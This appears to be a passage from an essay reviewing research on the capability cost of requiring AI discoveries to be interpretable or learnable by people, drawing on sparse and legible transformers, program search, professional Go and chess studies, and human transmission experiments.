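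In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari describe a computer search for new gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space with laser light. The search found many arrangements of lasers and mirrors that outperform the best human designs in simulation. Physicists understand every part of such an arrangement, but the whole can still baffle them. Krenn and his colleagues worked out the ideas behind some of the best designs only by studying them afterwards. A filter that kept only designs physicists could understand within a day would have rejected some that they could understand within several months.

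### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Machine-learning researchers have argued for years about whether a model that people can understand must be less accurate. Part of the dispute is mathematical. Let F be all the artifacts a search could produce and L the readable ones among them. If the search always finds the best artifact available, then

$$\text{tax}=\max_{a\in F}S(a)-\max_{a\in L}S(a)\ \ge 0.$$

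The tax can't be negative, because every artifact in L is also in F. It is zero if at least one of the best artifacts is readable, and positive otherwise.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that on many problems, choosing only among models people can read sacrifices almost no accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, many different models often predict almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. In her best-known example, a few rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted whether people would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts.

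Rudin's argument depends on there being many models that perform almost as well as the best one. That is plausible for predicting rearrest, where even the best models are often wrong and there may be little more to learn from the data. It is less plausible for images or sound, where a single pixel or sample means almost nothing. The argument is also weaker for discoveries, because the first artifact to reach a new level of performance has few known rivals. Many undiscovered rivals may exist, including a readable one, but the search would have to find it.

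Limiting program length sometimes must reduce performance. Suppose a program has to reproduce a table of n yes-or-no answers. There are 2ⁿ possible tables but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so those programs can reproduce fewer than one table in 1,000 and must get some answers wrong on the rest. Most of these tables have no pattern, however, and scientists study subjects because they expect to find patterns. Whether a limit reduces performance therefore depends on how much of the subject a short description can capture, which researchers usually can't know before they search.

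### Networks that people can read

AlphaGo's policies are neural networks, so if such a system had to produce only readable artifacts, its networks would have to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested one way to build readable networks. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace.

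They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The parts that remained are called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

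The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds differently to single and double marks. At the end of the text, the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy the right kind. A person can follow this from start to finish, though each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand took a researcher about a day to work out.

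Gao and colleagues found that setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights the same, made its circuits smaller but the model less capable. Capability and interpretability both improved when they made the network larger and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed. A larger network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron ends up with fewer of them.

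The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability, a tax of 9,900 to 99,900 percent in Leike's units. Better training methods could lower this, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never come close to the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a difficulty. The sparse models may be most useful as objects of study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could explain a large share of these models' individual weights, which isn't true of ordinary models.

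Mark Oskin of the University of Washington reports a much better tradeoff between readability and capability in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026). He replaced the usual neurons with units that perform simple logic. Each unit computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, which indicate how strongly two features are present. It then combines them as "A and B", which is A × B, or as "A and not B", which is A × (1 − B). If A is 1 and B is 0.2, the results are 0.2 and 0.8. The resulting 125-million-parameter language model performed about as well as an ordinary one of the same size.

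Reaching that point took some repair work. A unit is easiest to read when its values are close to 0 or 1, so Oskin added a penalty of v(1 − v) for every value v, which is largest at one half. Training then drove most of the units in one part of the network to constant values that carried no information. The average penalty explains why:

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)]=\mu(1-\mu)-\text{var}(v),$$

where μ is the average value and var is the variance, a measure of how much the value changes between inputs. A useful detector that is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A dead unit that is always 1 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, so its penalty is zero too.

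With this penalty, only 2 percent of the values in that part of the network were both decisive and responsive to the input. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 240 on a standard test, compared with 153 without the penalty. Oskin then added a second penalty for units whose values hardly changed. Perplexity fell to 144, and the share of such decisive, responsive values rose to 25 percent. Letting each unit learn its own mix of logical and ordinary operation raised the share to 78 percent at similar quality. Nearly all of the original loss therefore came from a badly designed penalty, and someone who had stopped at the first version would have greatly overestimated how much legibility reduces performance.

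Oskin's earlier papers show the same kind of progress. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that the model with logical units lost "a little grammar" until an added component recovered it, and that training stayed stable only if some units remained conventional. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) then extended the design, without losing quality, to the attention mechanism, which moves information between words.

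Oskin's success doesn't contradict the result from OpenAI, because his requirement is weaker. Gao and colleagues want a person to be able to trace a whole computation through a few connections. Oskin makes it clearer what each unit detects but doesn't restrict the connections that carry its output. A value can also be decisive without having a meaning that people recognise. The simplest method matched only 39 percent of the values to a recognisable category of words, and a more elaborate one matched 65 percent. Removing any single "and" unit hardly changed the model's performance, but removing all of them hurt it considerably. The model spreads its more abstract concepts over many units, so someone who read the units one by one would miss them. All of Oskin's results come from single training runs of a small model.

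Oskin also tried discouraging units from being active at the same time. Changing one concept typically meant editing 562 units in the original model and a single unit in the new one. Scores on the usual tests didn't drop. But units that are never active together can't share building blocks, and Oskin warns that such a model may be worse at combining familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations, which those tests don't measure. An open-ended system has to combine concepts this way constantly, so it could lose the ability it needs most without its scores dropping.

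### When the readable version performs better

The formula for the tax assumes a search that always finds the best artifact and scores it perfectly. Real searches have limited time and tests, so a search among only readable artifacts can find a better one than an unrestricted search does, which makes the tax negative.

Short programs have one such advantage, because a search is less likely to overrate them. Suppose a program's true score is its average on all cases of some kind, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search measures the score on n cases drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program of up to b bits satisfies

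$$|S_{\text{measured}}-S_{\text{true}}|\le\sqrt{\frac{(b+1)\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test cases and 95 percent confidence, the measured score of any program of up to 100 bits is within about 6 percentage points of its true score. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, the margin is about 19 points, because a search with more programs to choose from is more likely to find one that passes the tests by luck. These margins are worst cases, and they don't apply if the program is later used on cases of a different kind.

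Goldie and colleagues' results are relevant to that harder situation. In the first row of their results, the language model's code did worst on familiar tasks and best on new ones. They think this is because the code stayed close to a human-written rule that already worked on a wide range of tasks. If so, the advantage on new tasks came from human experience as much as from readability. The fitted formulas generally did not improve on the networks, contrary to what some earlier researchers had suggested. Training a second network to imitate the first sometimes improved performance, although the second network was just as unreadable.

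Readable code also doesn't protect a search from overfitting, which means doing well on the tests the search used and badly elsewhere. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from the contest problems on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems checked. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its score on the public tests had risen.

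Debugging is a more dependable benefit. Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse models estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the text so far. They realised that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. When they tried one, the model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. Reading the sparse model had helped them find a fault in models they couldn't read.

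Reuse can help even more, as it did when the FunSearch researchers noticed the symmetry. *ResearchEVO* makes a similar claim about a method its system produced, based on four yes-or-no properties that the paper says physicists can understand and build on. It doesn't report anyone having done so.

A search usually compares artifacts by their scores when it finds them, but the benefits of debugging and reuse come later. In the example with four programs, the 30-line program at first scores 4 points lower than the 100-line program, which nobody could repair. If an engineer reads the 30-line program and fixes a mistake that adds 6 points, it ends up 2 points ahead.

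### Short searches and long ones

In all of these searches, people chose the task and defined the score. An open-ended system would keep moving on to new tasks, and people would have to decide afterwards which of its artifacts were valuable. But like an open-ended system, program searches build new artifacts out of old ones. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so outside researchers can study this kind of search without access to Google's system.

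But the chains of artifacts are short. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program was typically six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems. Each run had 100 attempts, most of which did not lead to the best program. About 30 percent of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, so the systems were far from producing endless novelty. A rule that discards an occasional stepping stone may do little harm over six steps but a great deal over thousands. The growth in length and constants could also continue, in which case a limit that hardly matters after 100 attempts would eventually exclude nearly everything.

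A more direct test would be to run POET twice with the same amount of computing, once with ordinary neural networks as agents and once with short programs. Each run would invent its own terrains, so a high score might only mean that the terrains were easy. Researchers would therefore also have to test each population of agents on the other run's terrains.

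## How much of what machines discover can people learn?

The less people can learn of what a system discovers, the more of its work would be lost under a rule that lets it keep only what they can learn from. The best evidence on how much people can learn comes from Go and chess, where programs have been stronger than any human for years, and from laboratory experiments in which people pass a machine's strategy on to one another.

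Someone who studies a machine's move may learn only to copy it, or may also learn to use the same idea in a new position, put the idea into words, or explain why it works. Few of the studies test for more than the first two of these abilities.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) rated more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the Go program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after KataGo's own top choice. They rated a move as better when the gap between the two estimates was smaller.

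By this measure, professional play hardly improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. The comparison controls for differences between individual players, so stronger players entering the profession don't fully explain the improvement.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first novel move in each game. If an earlier game had the same first nine moves in the same order, but none had the same first ten, the tenth was the novel move. Novel moves had been coming later and later as the stock of recorded games grew, but after 2016 they started coming earlier. Their quality also changed. The table shows average quality in points on the index, relative to a familiar move before the programs arrived.

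| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60. The study's title slightly overstates this result, because novel moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones. But professionals could now leave the known openings and lose almost nothing.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40 percent of moves matched KataGo's top choice, but the quality of the other 60 percent also rose. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best replies. Moves 21 to 50 still improved. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's top choice.

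Professionals had therefore learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions. They may not have known why their moves worked, since a player with only a feel for the shapes that programs tend to make would also pass every one of these tests. Using KataGo to judge the moves also biases the results, because players learned from similar programs and may have picked up the programs' mistakes along with their strengths. The attacks that beat KataGo show that it can badly misjudge a position, though such positions are presumably rare in professional games.

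The historical record alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, describes better evidence from a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new open-source software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

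AlphaGo had won its famous match almost a year before that release. Players apparently learned less from watching its games than from having a program they could consult about any position. A requirement that people be able to learn from a system's artifacts may therefore be easier to meet if they can also query the system.

The improvement left professionals far behind the machines. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win

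$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(5185-3900)/400}}$$

of their games against it, or about one in 1,600. Hughes and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues for the claim that people can win more often against AlphaGo by studying how it plays. But Shin and colleagues measured the quality of professionals' moves, not their results against AlphaGo, and with a gap this wide a better win rate would be very hard to detect. The evidence that people could learn from AlphaGo is good, but it is less direct than the claim implies.

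### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals decided for themselves what to study, whereas a team based mainly at Google DeepMind searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people didn't already have. Much of what AlphaZero had learned was familiar. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the unfamiliar ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first released as a 2023 preprint titled *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

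They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector v, which assigns a weight to each neuron in one layer of the network. To find such vectors, they used the tree of possible continuations that AlphaZero examines before it moves. One line of play comes out best and others come out worse. If an idea lies behind the best line, it should show up more strongly there, so they required

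$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the neurons' activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. For a plan that works by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. Among the vectors that meet the condition, the method picks one with few nonzero weights, to keep out irrelevant information. Suppose one neuron's activations are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 along the better line and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 along the worse one. A vector with a single positive weight on that neuron would satisfy the condition at every step.

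To concentrate on advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They still found many vectors that represented well-known concepts or applied to only one position, so they added two filters.

The teachability filter tested whether another player could learn the concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions where the concept applied. Schut and colleagues trained it to match the finished version's moves in some of those positions, then tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. For the concepts they report, the student learned as much from a small set of examples as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of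 ordinary training.

The novelty filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games could.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first solved four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no explanation, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

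| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than their statistics imply. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But scores change by whole puzzles. They rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the standard error across the 13 concepts can't be below about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still respectable for such a small study.

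The grandmasters also had no comparison like the student's random positions, so some of their gain may have come from realising that the puzzles called for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players, who look for unobvious ideas all the time. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would help to test this.

One puzzle shows why copying a move is not enough. The grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the same line would leave White in a lost position. A player who memorised the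 bishop move without understanding its purpose wouldn't know when the sacrifice was sound.

On new puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four, so they may well have learned something general. Grandmasters' comments also show that they could follow the reasoning behind individual plans, even ones they called "not natural". But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of this concept have in common, so the grandmaster seems to have learned to recognise something that nobody can yet describe precisely.

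### What the teachability filter discarded

The teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of those that remained. Out of every 1,000 concepts, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The filtering that removed 97.6 percent of the concepts involved no people, so the figure doesn't show how much of what AlphaZero discovered is beyond human learning. The pool also contained familiar concepts and flukes that weren't worth keeping. Schut and colleagues also attribute the figure to how they chose the student, which could not already have the concept. The filtering may have removed many concepts because earlier versions of AlphaZero already had them.

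The filter is a working example of a proxy observer, and the grandmasters' results give a rough idea of how well it stood in for people. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts it had passed, so it may have been too lenient about some of the other five. The student has the same kind of network as its teacher, so it could learn AlphaZero's ideas more quickly than any person. We don't know whether the filter was also too strict, because the grandmasters were never tested on concepts it had rejected. Adding a few dozen of those to the puzzles would have given a much better estimate of how many concepts such a rule discards that people could have learned.

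AlphaZero also kept every concept after the filtering and played as well as before. In effect, the filter only restricted which concepts were released. To measure a legibility tax, researchers would have to suppress the rejected concepts inside the network and measure how many Elo points it lost. It would be better still to suppress only the concepts that people had tried and failed to learn.

### Passing a discovery from person to person

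A discovery that a few experts learn can still disappear when they retire. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people preserve what they learn from a machine. The 177 participants played a game on a network of six points, where each move between points won or lost a known amount. They were arranged in chains of eight players, and in half of the chains the second player was an algorithm. Players watched the previous player's eight moves, saw that player's score, and then had 15 seconds to choose eight moves on the same network.

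People tend not to explore a path that begins with a big loss, even when larger gains lie beyond it. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite tendency but tuned it to play about as well as a person overall. On networks where the human tendency lowers scores, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than they would have without it. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and later players had no advantage.

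Distrust of machines can't explain the loss, because nobody knew whether the previous player was human. People copied about 17 percent fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from human ones, after adjusting for how well the solutions scored. They also copied less from human solutions that contained big losses. Players could see the algorithm's whole solution, including the network, the moves and the score, and only had to repeat it. So a discovery can be legible and still be lost because it goes against people's habits.

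Brinkmann and a partly different team got a better result three years later, in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. They recruited 1,155 people and arranged them in 30 populations of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines trained on 1,000 networks. A player who took the biggest gain at every step could make at most 2,000 points in ten moves. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach seven gains of 400, for a total of 2,650.

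In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered this strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. The other six adopted it but later lost it. Every network was new, so players couldn't succeed by copying a route and had to learn the rule behind it. When asked to describe their approach, between 30 and 50 percent of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations mentioned the rule, but this doesn't show that they knew why early losses led to better results.

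The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. In the later one, the machine played much better than people, the rule was general, and learners practised on four networks with feedback. Learners could also choose whom to learn from after seeing the scores of five earlier players, and 90 percent of the first learners chose a machine. This choice was probably important, because in a computer simulation of the same set-up, machines helped hard-to-discover strategies survive when learners copied the best performer, but not when they copied someone at random.

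The successful strategy can also be stated in one sentence. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies without a machine's help, while strategies that depended on long, exact sequences of actions were too complex for them to learn and pass on. The researchers had to adjust the task until the strategy was too hard for people to find alone but simple enough to learn and pass on, so nine out of 15 isn't an estimate of how many machine discoveries people can preserve. The result does suggest that a learnability rule would tend to keep discoveries with a short general principle behind them.

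Groups of eight can also lose an idea by chance. The team cites earlier research on cultural evolution, which found that larger populations retain complex skills better. Repeated contact with the machine may also help. In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, the gain lasted when algorithms appeared repeatedly along the chain, not just once.

### Systems designed to teach

In all of these studies, people learned from systems that were not built to teach them. Hughes and colleagues suggest favoring open-ended systems designed to teach human observers. If such systems worked, people could follow more of what a machine found, so a rule requiring learnability would exclude less of it.

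A shared vocabulary may help people learn what machines discover. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts and should create new words for them. A useful new word must be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. In the bishop puzzle, a name for the exact sequence of moves would almost never apply again, and a name that meant "careful preparation" would be too broad to teach anything. A name that meant "a detour that provokes a weakness" might be about right.

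Hewitt and colleagues created one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both words give people control over a model, but these demonstrations don't test the harder task of teaching people a concept that only the machine has. The chess study avoided this difficulty by relying on champions' ability to learn from examples alone, though Schut and colleagues accept that other fields may need new language and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

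Written explanations could also help discoveries survive. In the experiment with 30 populations, players wrote down their strategies, but the next generation never saw these notes. Repeating the experiment and showing the notes to the next generation would show whether a brief explanation could have preserved the strategy in the six populations that lost it.

A system can help people perform well without teaching them. Brinkmann and colleagues describe earlier work by Lieder and others, who added artificial points to certain moves so that a short-sighted player would be drawn to the best ones. People's scores rose significantly, but it remained unclear whether the benefit would last once the points were removed. Anyone who claims a system teaches should therefore test its users after taking it away.

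### Which people, how much time and what test?

An average Go player loses the ability to follow a program like AlphaZero before an expert does, so requiring only that work be "learnable to humans" leaves most of the standard undefined. These studies differed widely in who had to learn, what they learned from, and how they had to show what they had learned.

| Study | Learners | Chance to learn | Test | What success shows |
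|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Professional Go players | Up to five years with the programs | Quality of moves in real games | Using ideas in new positions |
| Schut and colleagues | Four chess champions | 12 to 16 solved puzzles | New puzzles | Using an idea in new positions |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 177 people recruited online | One 15-second replay | Score on the same network | Copying a solution |
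| *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* | 1,155 people recruited online | Four networks with a demonstrator | Scores on new networks, written strategy | Using a rule and stating it |

The amount of capability lost could vary enormously depending on who must be able to learn the system's ideas. If a chess system could keep only ideas that an average club player can learn, it would probably have to give up many that the four champions learned from a few examples. If only the champions had to understand the ideas, the system could keep more of them, but everyone else would have to trust the champions' judgment. A small group of experts may be enough for oversight, but many more people need to understand a discovery for a field to build on it.

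The timing of the test matters just as much. Professional Go players took up to two years to make most of their gains, so a test after one month would have rejected much of what they eventually learned. A test immediately after a lesson can accept things that people later forget. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone working through Wikipedia who struggles with an article on the chain rule because they have forgotten what a derivative is. In the experiment with 30 populations, people typically finished in under 14 minutes, so the results are weak evidence of what they would remember a month later.

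None of the four studies tested whether people could explain why a discovery works, though overseers would often want that kind of understanding. In chess, a suitable test would be to move the pawn on h6 and ask players whether the queen sacrifice still wins. A player who knew why it worked would see that it fails without a pawn on that square.

### From games to science

It is unusually easy for people to learn from machines in Go and chess. Hughes and colleagues think human observers can learn from the programs' novel play largely because people invented both games. Humans did not invent the rules that govern proteins, which may help explain why people have learned from AlphaGo but not yet from AlphaFold.

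Games also make it easy to see which ideas are better. Players in the transmission experiments saw scores, and a Go professional can have a program evaluate a position in seconds, but a scientist may wait years to find out whether a strange new theory is right. Learners who can't tell good ideas from bad ones are more like the simulated agents that copied someone at random and got no lasting benefit from the machines.

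The studies also mostly tested discoveries that were likely to be learnable. Schut and colleagues chose concepts that a student network had already learned, and the 2025 transmission experiment used a task that had been adjusted in pilot studies so that its solution was hard to discover but possible to pass on. Their success rates therefore don't show what share of an open-ended system's discoveries a scientific community could absorb. Results from four world champions are also weak evidence of what ordinary members of such a community could learn.

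Each experiment also taught people a single strategy or a few separate concepts. In an open-ended system, later artifacts build on earlier ones, so people have to keep up with the whole sequence. Researchers could test this in chess by teaching one group of players concepts from an early version of AlphaZero and then concepts from a later version, and teaching a second group only the later concepts. They would then measure whether the first group learned the later concepts faster.

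## Does a legibility requirement cap discovery permanently?

An open-ended system that may keep only what people can learn from will sometimes have to wait for them. This rule causes only a delay if the system eventually reaches everything it would have reached without it. The rule imposes a ceiling if the system never keeps anything above some level. It can also leave a gap, a discovery that people could have understood but that the system never makes because every route to it passes through something they couldn't follow.

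Nobody has run an open-ended system under a legibility requirement for long enough to see whether it caps discovery permanently. The arguments come from logic, complexity theory and evolutionary search, and they depend on assumptions about people and about the subject the system explores.

### A toy model

An invented model shows how the outcomes differ. Every artifact has a difficulty, and the observer has a level k. The observer can learn any artifact of difficulty up to k + 2. Learning one raises k by 1, but never above that artifact's difficulty, so easy material eventually stops helping. The system must discard anything the observer can't learn.

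If the observer starts at k = 10 and artifacts of every difficulty exist, the first artifact it learns has difficulty 12, the second 13, and the nth 11 + n, so it reaches difficulty 20 with its ninth artifact. Without the rule, the system might have produced that artifact straight away, so the rule has caused a delay.

If each of the nine artifacts takes a month to learn, the delay is nine months. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the nine take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 months, or about 43 years, and the tenth takes another 43 years. A delay that grows this way caps discovery for practical purposes.

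Now suppose that k can't go above 15. The observer can then learn artifacts only up to difficulty 17, so the legibility requirement caps discovery at that level however long the system waits.

To see the effect of a gap, suppose again that k can rise without limit, but that no artifacts exist at difficulty 14 or 15. The observer learns what it can from artifacts at 12 and 13 until k = 13. It then stalls, because it could learn from artifacts at 14 or 15, but the next one is at 16. If only difficulty 14 were missing, the observer could go straight from 13 to 15.

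The stalled observer and the one with the ceiling look the same from outside, because both have stopped improving. But a good textbook chapter of difficulty 15 would raise the stalled observer to 14, and it could then learn the artifact at 16, while no textbook would help the observer with the ceiling. The model's least realistic feature is that it treats difficulty as a fixed number, when a new idea can make a whole subject easier.

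### Limited memory

Hughes and colleagues imagine a Wikipedia reader who starts to forget earlier articles once their memory is full. This example shows why people might reach a ceiling. In a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would understand every article, and so find nothing new, before running out of memory.

A counting argument makes the memory limit exact. Suppose an observer with only eight possible memory states studies a fixed sequence of artifacts. Its prediction of artifact 10 depends only on its memory state, so its loss on that artifact can take at most eight values. But strict learnability requires this loss to fall with each artifact the observer sees, so it must take nine different values as the observer sees artifacts 1 through 9. An observer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so no fixed sequence can stay strictly learnable for it beyond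 artifact 2ᴹ + 1.

This limit applies to any finite machine as well as to people, but for a human brain 2ᴹ is so large that nobody will ever reach it. It restricts how long predictions can keep improving, not how difficult an artifact can be. A more practical limit is how much a person must hold in mind to follow a single artifact.

People get around that limit by writing things down, dividing subjects among specialists, and finding shorter ways to express what they know. Hughes and colleagues offer a second definition of open-endedness that fits this better. An artifact's novelty is the number of bits an observer needs to describe it, given what the observer has already seen, and a sequence of artifacts is learnable if seeing more of it reduces that number. For example, a new proof might take 1,000 bits to describe at first and 400 after a year of study, because the observer has learned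 a shorter way to describe it.

The limit in the Wikipedia example therefore applies to one reader with a fixed memory and no notes. A community reaches a limit only when it can neither compress its knowledge further nor divide it among more people. Dividing it also makes oversight harder, because the combined knowledge may contain a danger that no single specialist can see.

### Proofs too long to read

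In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that some theorems have enormously long proofs in one formal system but short ones in a stronger system. First-order arithmetic can make general statements about numbers, second-order arithmetic can also make them about sets of numbers, third-order about sets of those sets, and so on. As Buss states the theorem in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, at each step up, no computable function of the length of a proof in the higher system bounds the length of the shortest proof in the lower one. Gödel never gave a proof, but other logicians proved versions of the theorem. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof that measures length by the number of steps, for arithmetic with ordinary addition and multiplication.

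The philosopher George Boolos devised an example, which Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, explain in detail. It uses a function f with three rules:

$$f(x,1)=2,\qquad f(1,y+1)=f(1,y)+2,\qquad f(x+1,y+1)=f(x,\,f(x+1,y)).$$

The third rule makes f grow extremely fast. f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2 to the power y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos, each the exponent of the one below. f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Suppose that 1 has some property, and that whenever a number has it, so does the next number. The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has the property too.

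A first-order proof without lemmas must go from 1 to f(5, 5) one number at a time, which takes more steps than there are atoms in the universe. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), lemmas wouldn't help, because first-order logic can't express the one needed, which is about properties in general.

Second-order logic allows a short proof. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. The proof first shows that f(1, y) belongs to every inductive set for y = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It then shows that if the same holds for f(x, y), it also holds for f(x + 1, y). Applying that step four times extends the result from x = 1 to x = 5, which nearly completes the proof.

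A rule that required first-order proofs would therefore exclude a theorem that any mathematics student could follow. The obstacle is the language, which people can change. Speed-up theorems limit only observers who stay with one system. People sometimes have good reason to stay, because a stronger system rests on assumptions that the weaker one can't justify. For example, first-order arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Adding its consistency as an axiom makes some enormous proofs short, but people have to decide on other grounds whether to trust the axiom.

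Whichever proof system people choose, some short theorems will have only enormous proofs. Otherwise, some computable function of a theorem's length would limit the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by searching every proof up to that limit. It follows from work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 that no program can do this for arithmetic.

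That limits machines as well as people, because an enormous proof is too long for either. Requiring that people can read the proofs excludes only theorems whose shortest proofs are too long for people but short enough for the machine. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is in that range for now, though a readable proof may exist. Nobody knows how many important theorems will stay in that range after people look for shorter proofs.

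Benzmüller and colleagues also report that in 2022 no automated theorem prover for higher-order logic could solve Boolos's problem unaided. The hard part was choosing the concepts. When the researchers supplied two definitions, one of them the definition of an inductive set, several provers found the lemmas and a short proof by themselves.

### Stepping stones that people can't read

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study evolutionary search, argue that the steps leading to an ambitious discovery rarely resemble it. They give the example of the first computer, whose builders used vacuum tubes, a technology whose history had nothing to do with computers.

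Much of the experimental evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that shows users a set of images, lets them pick the most appealing ones, and produces variations on those. Users can publish an image for others to continue from. One lineage led to a picture of a skull in 74 generations, through images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

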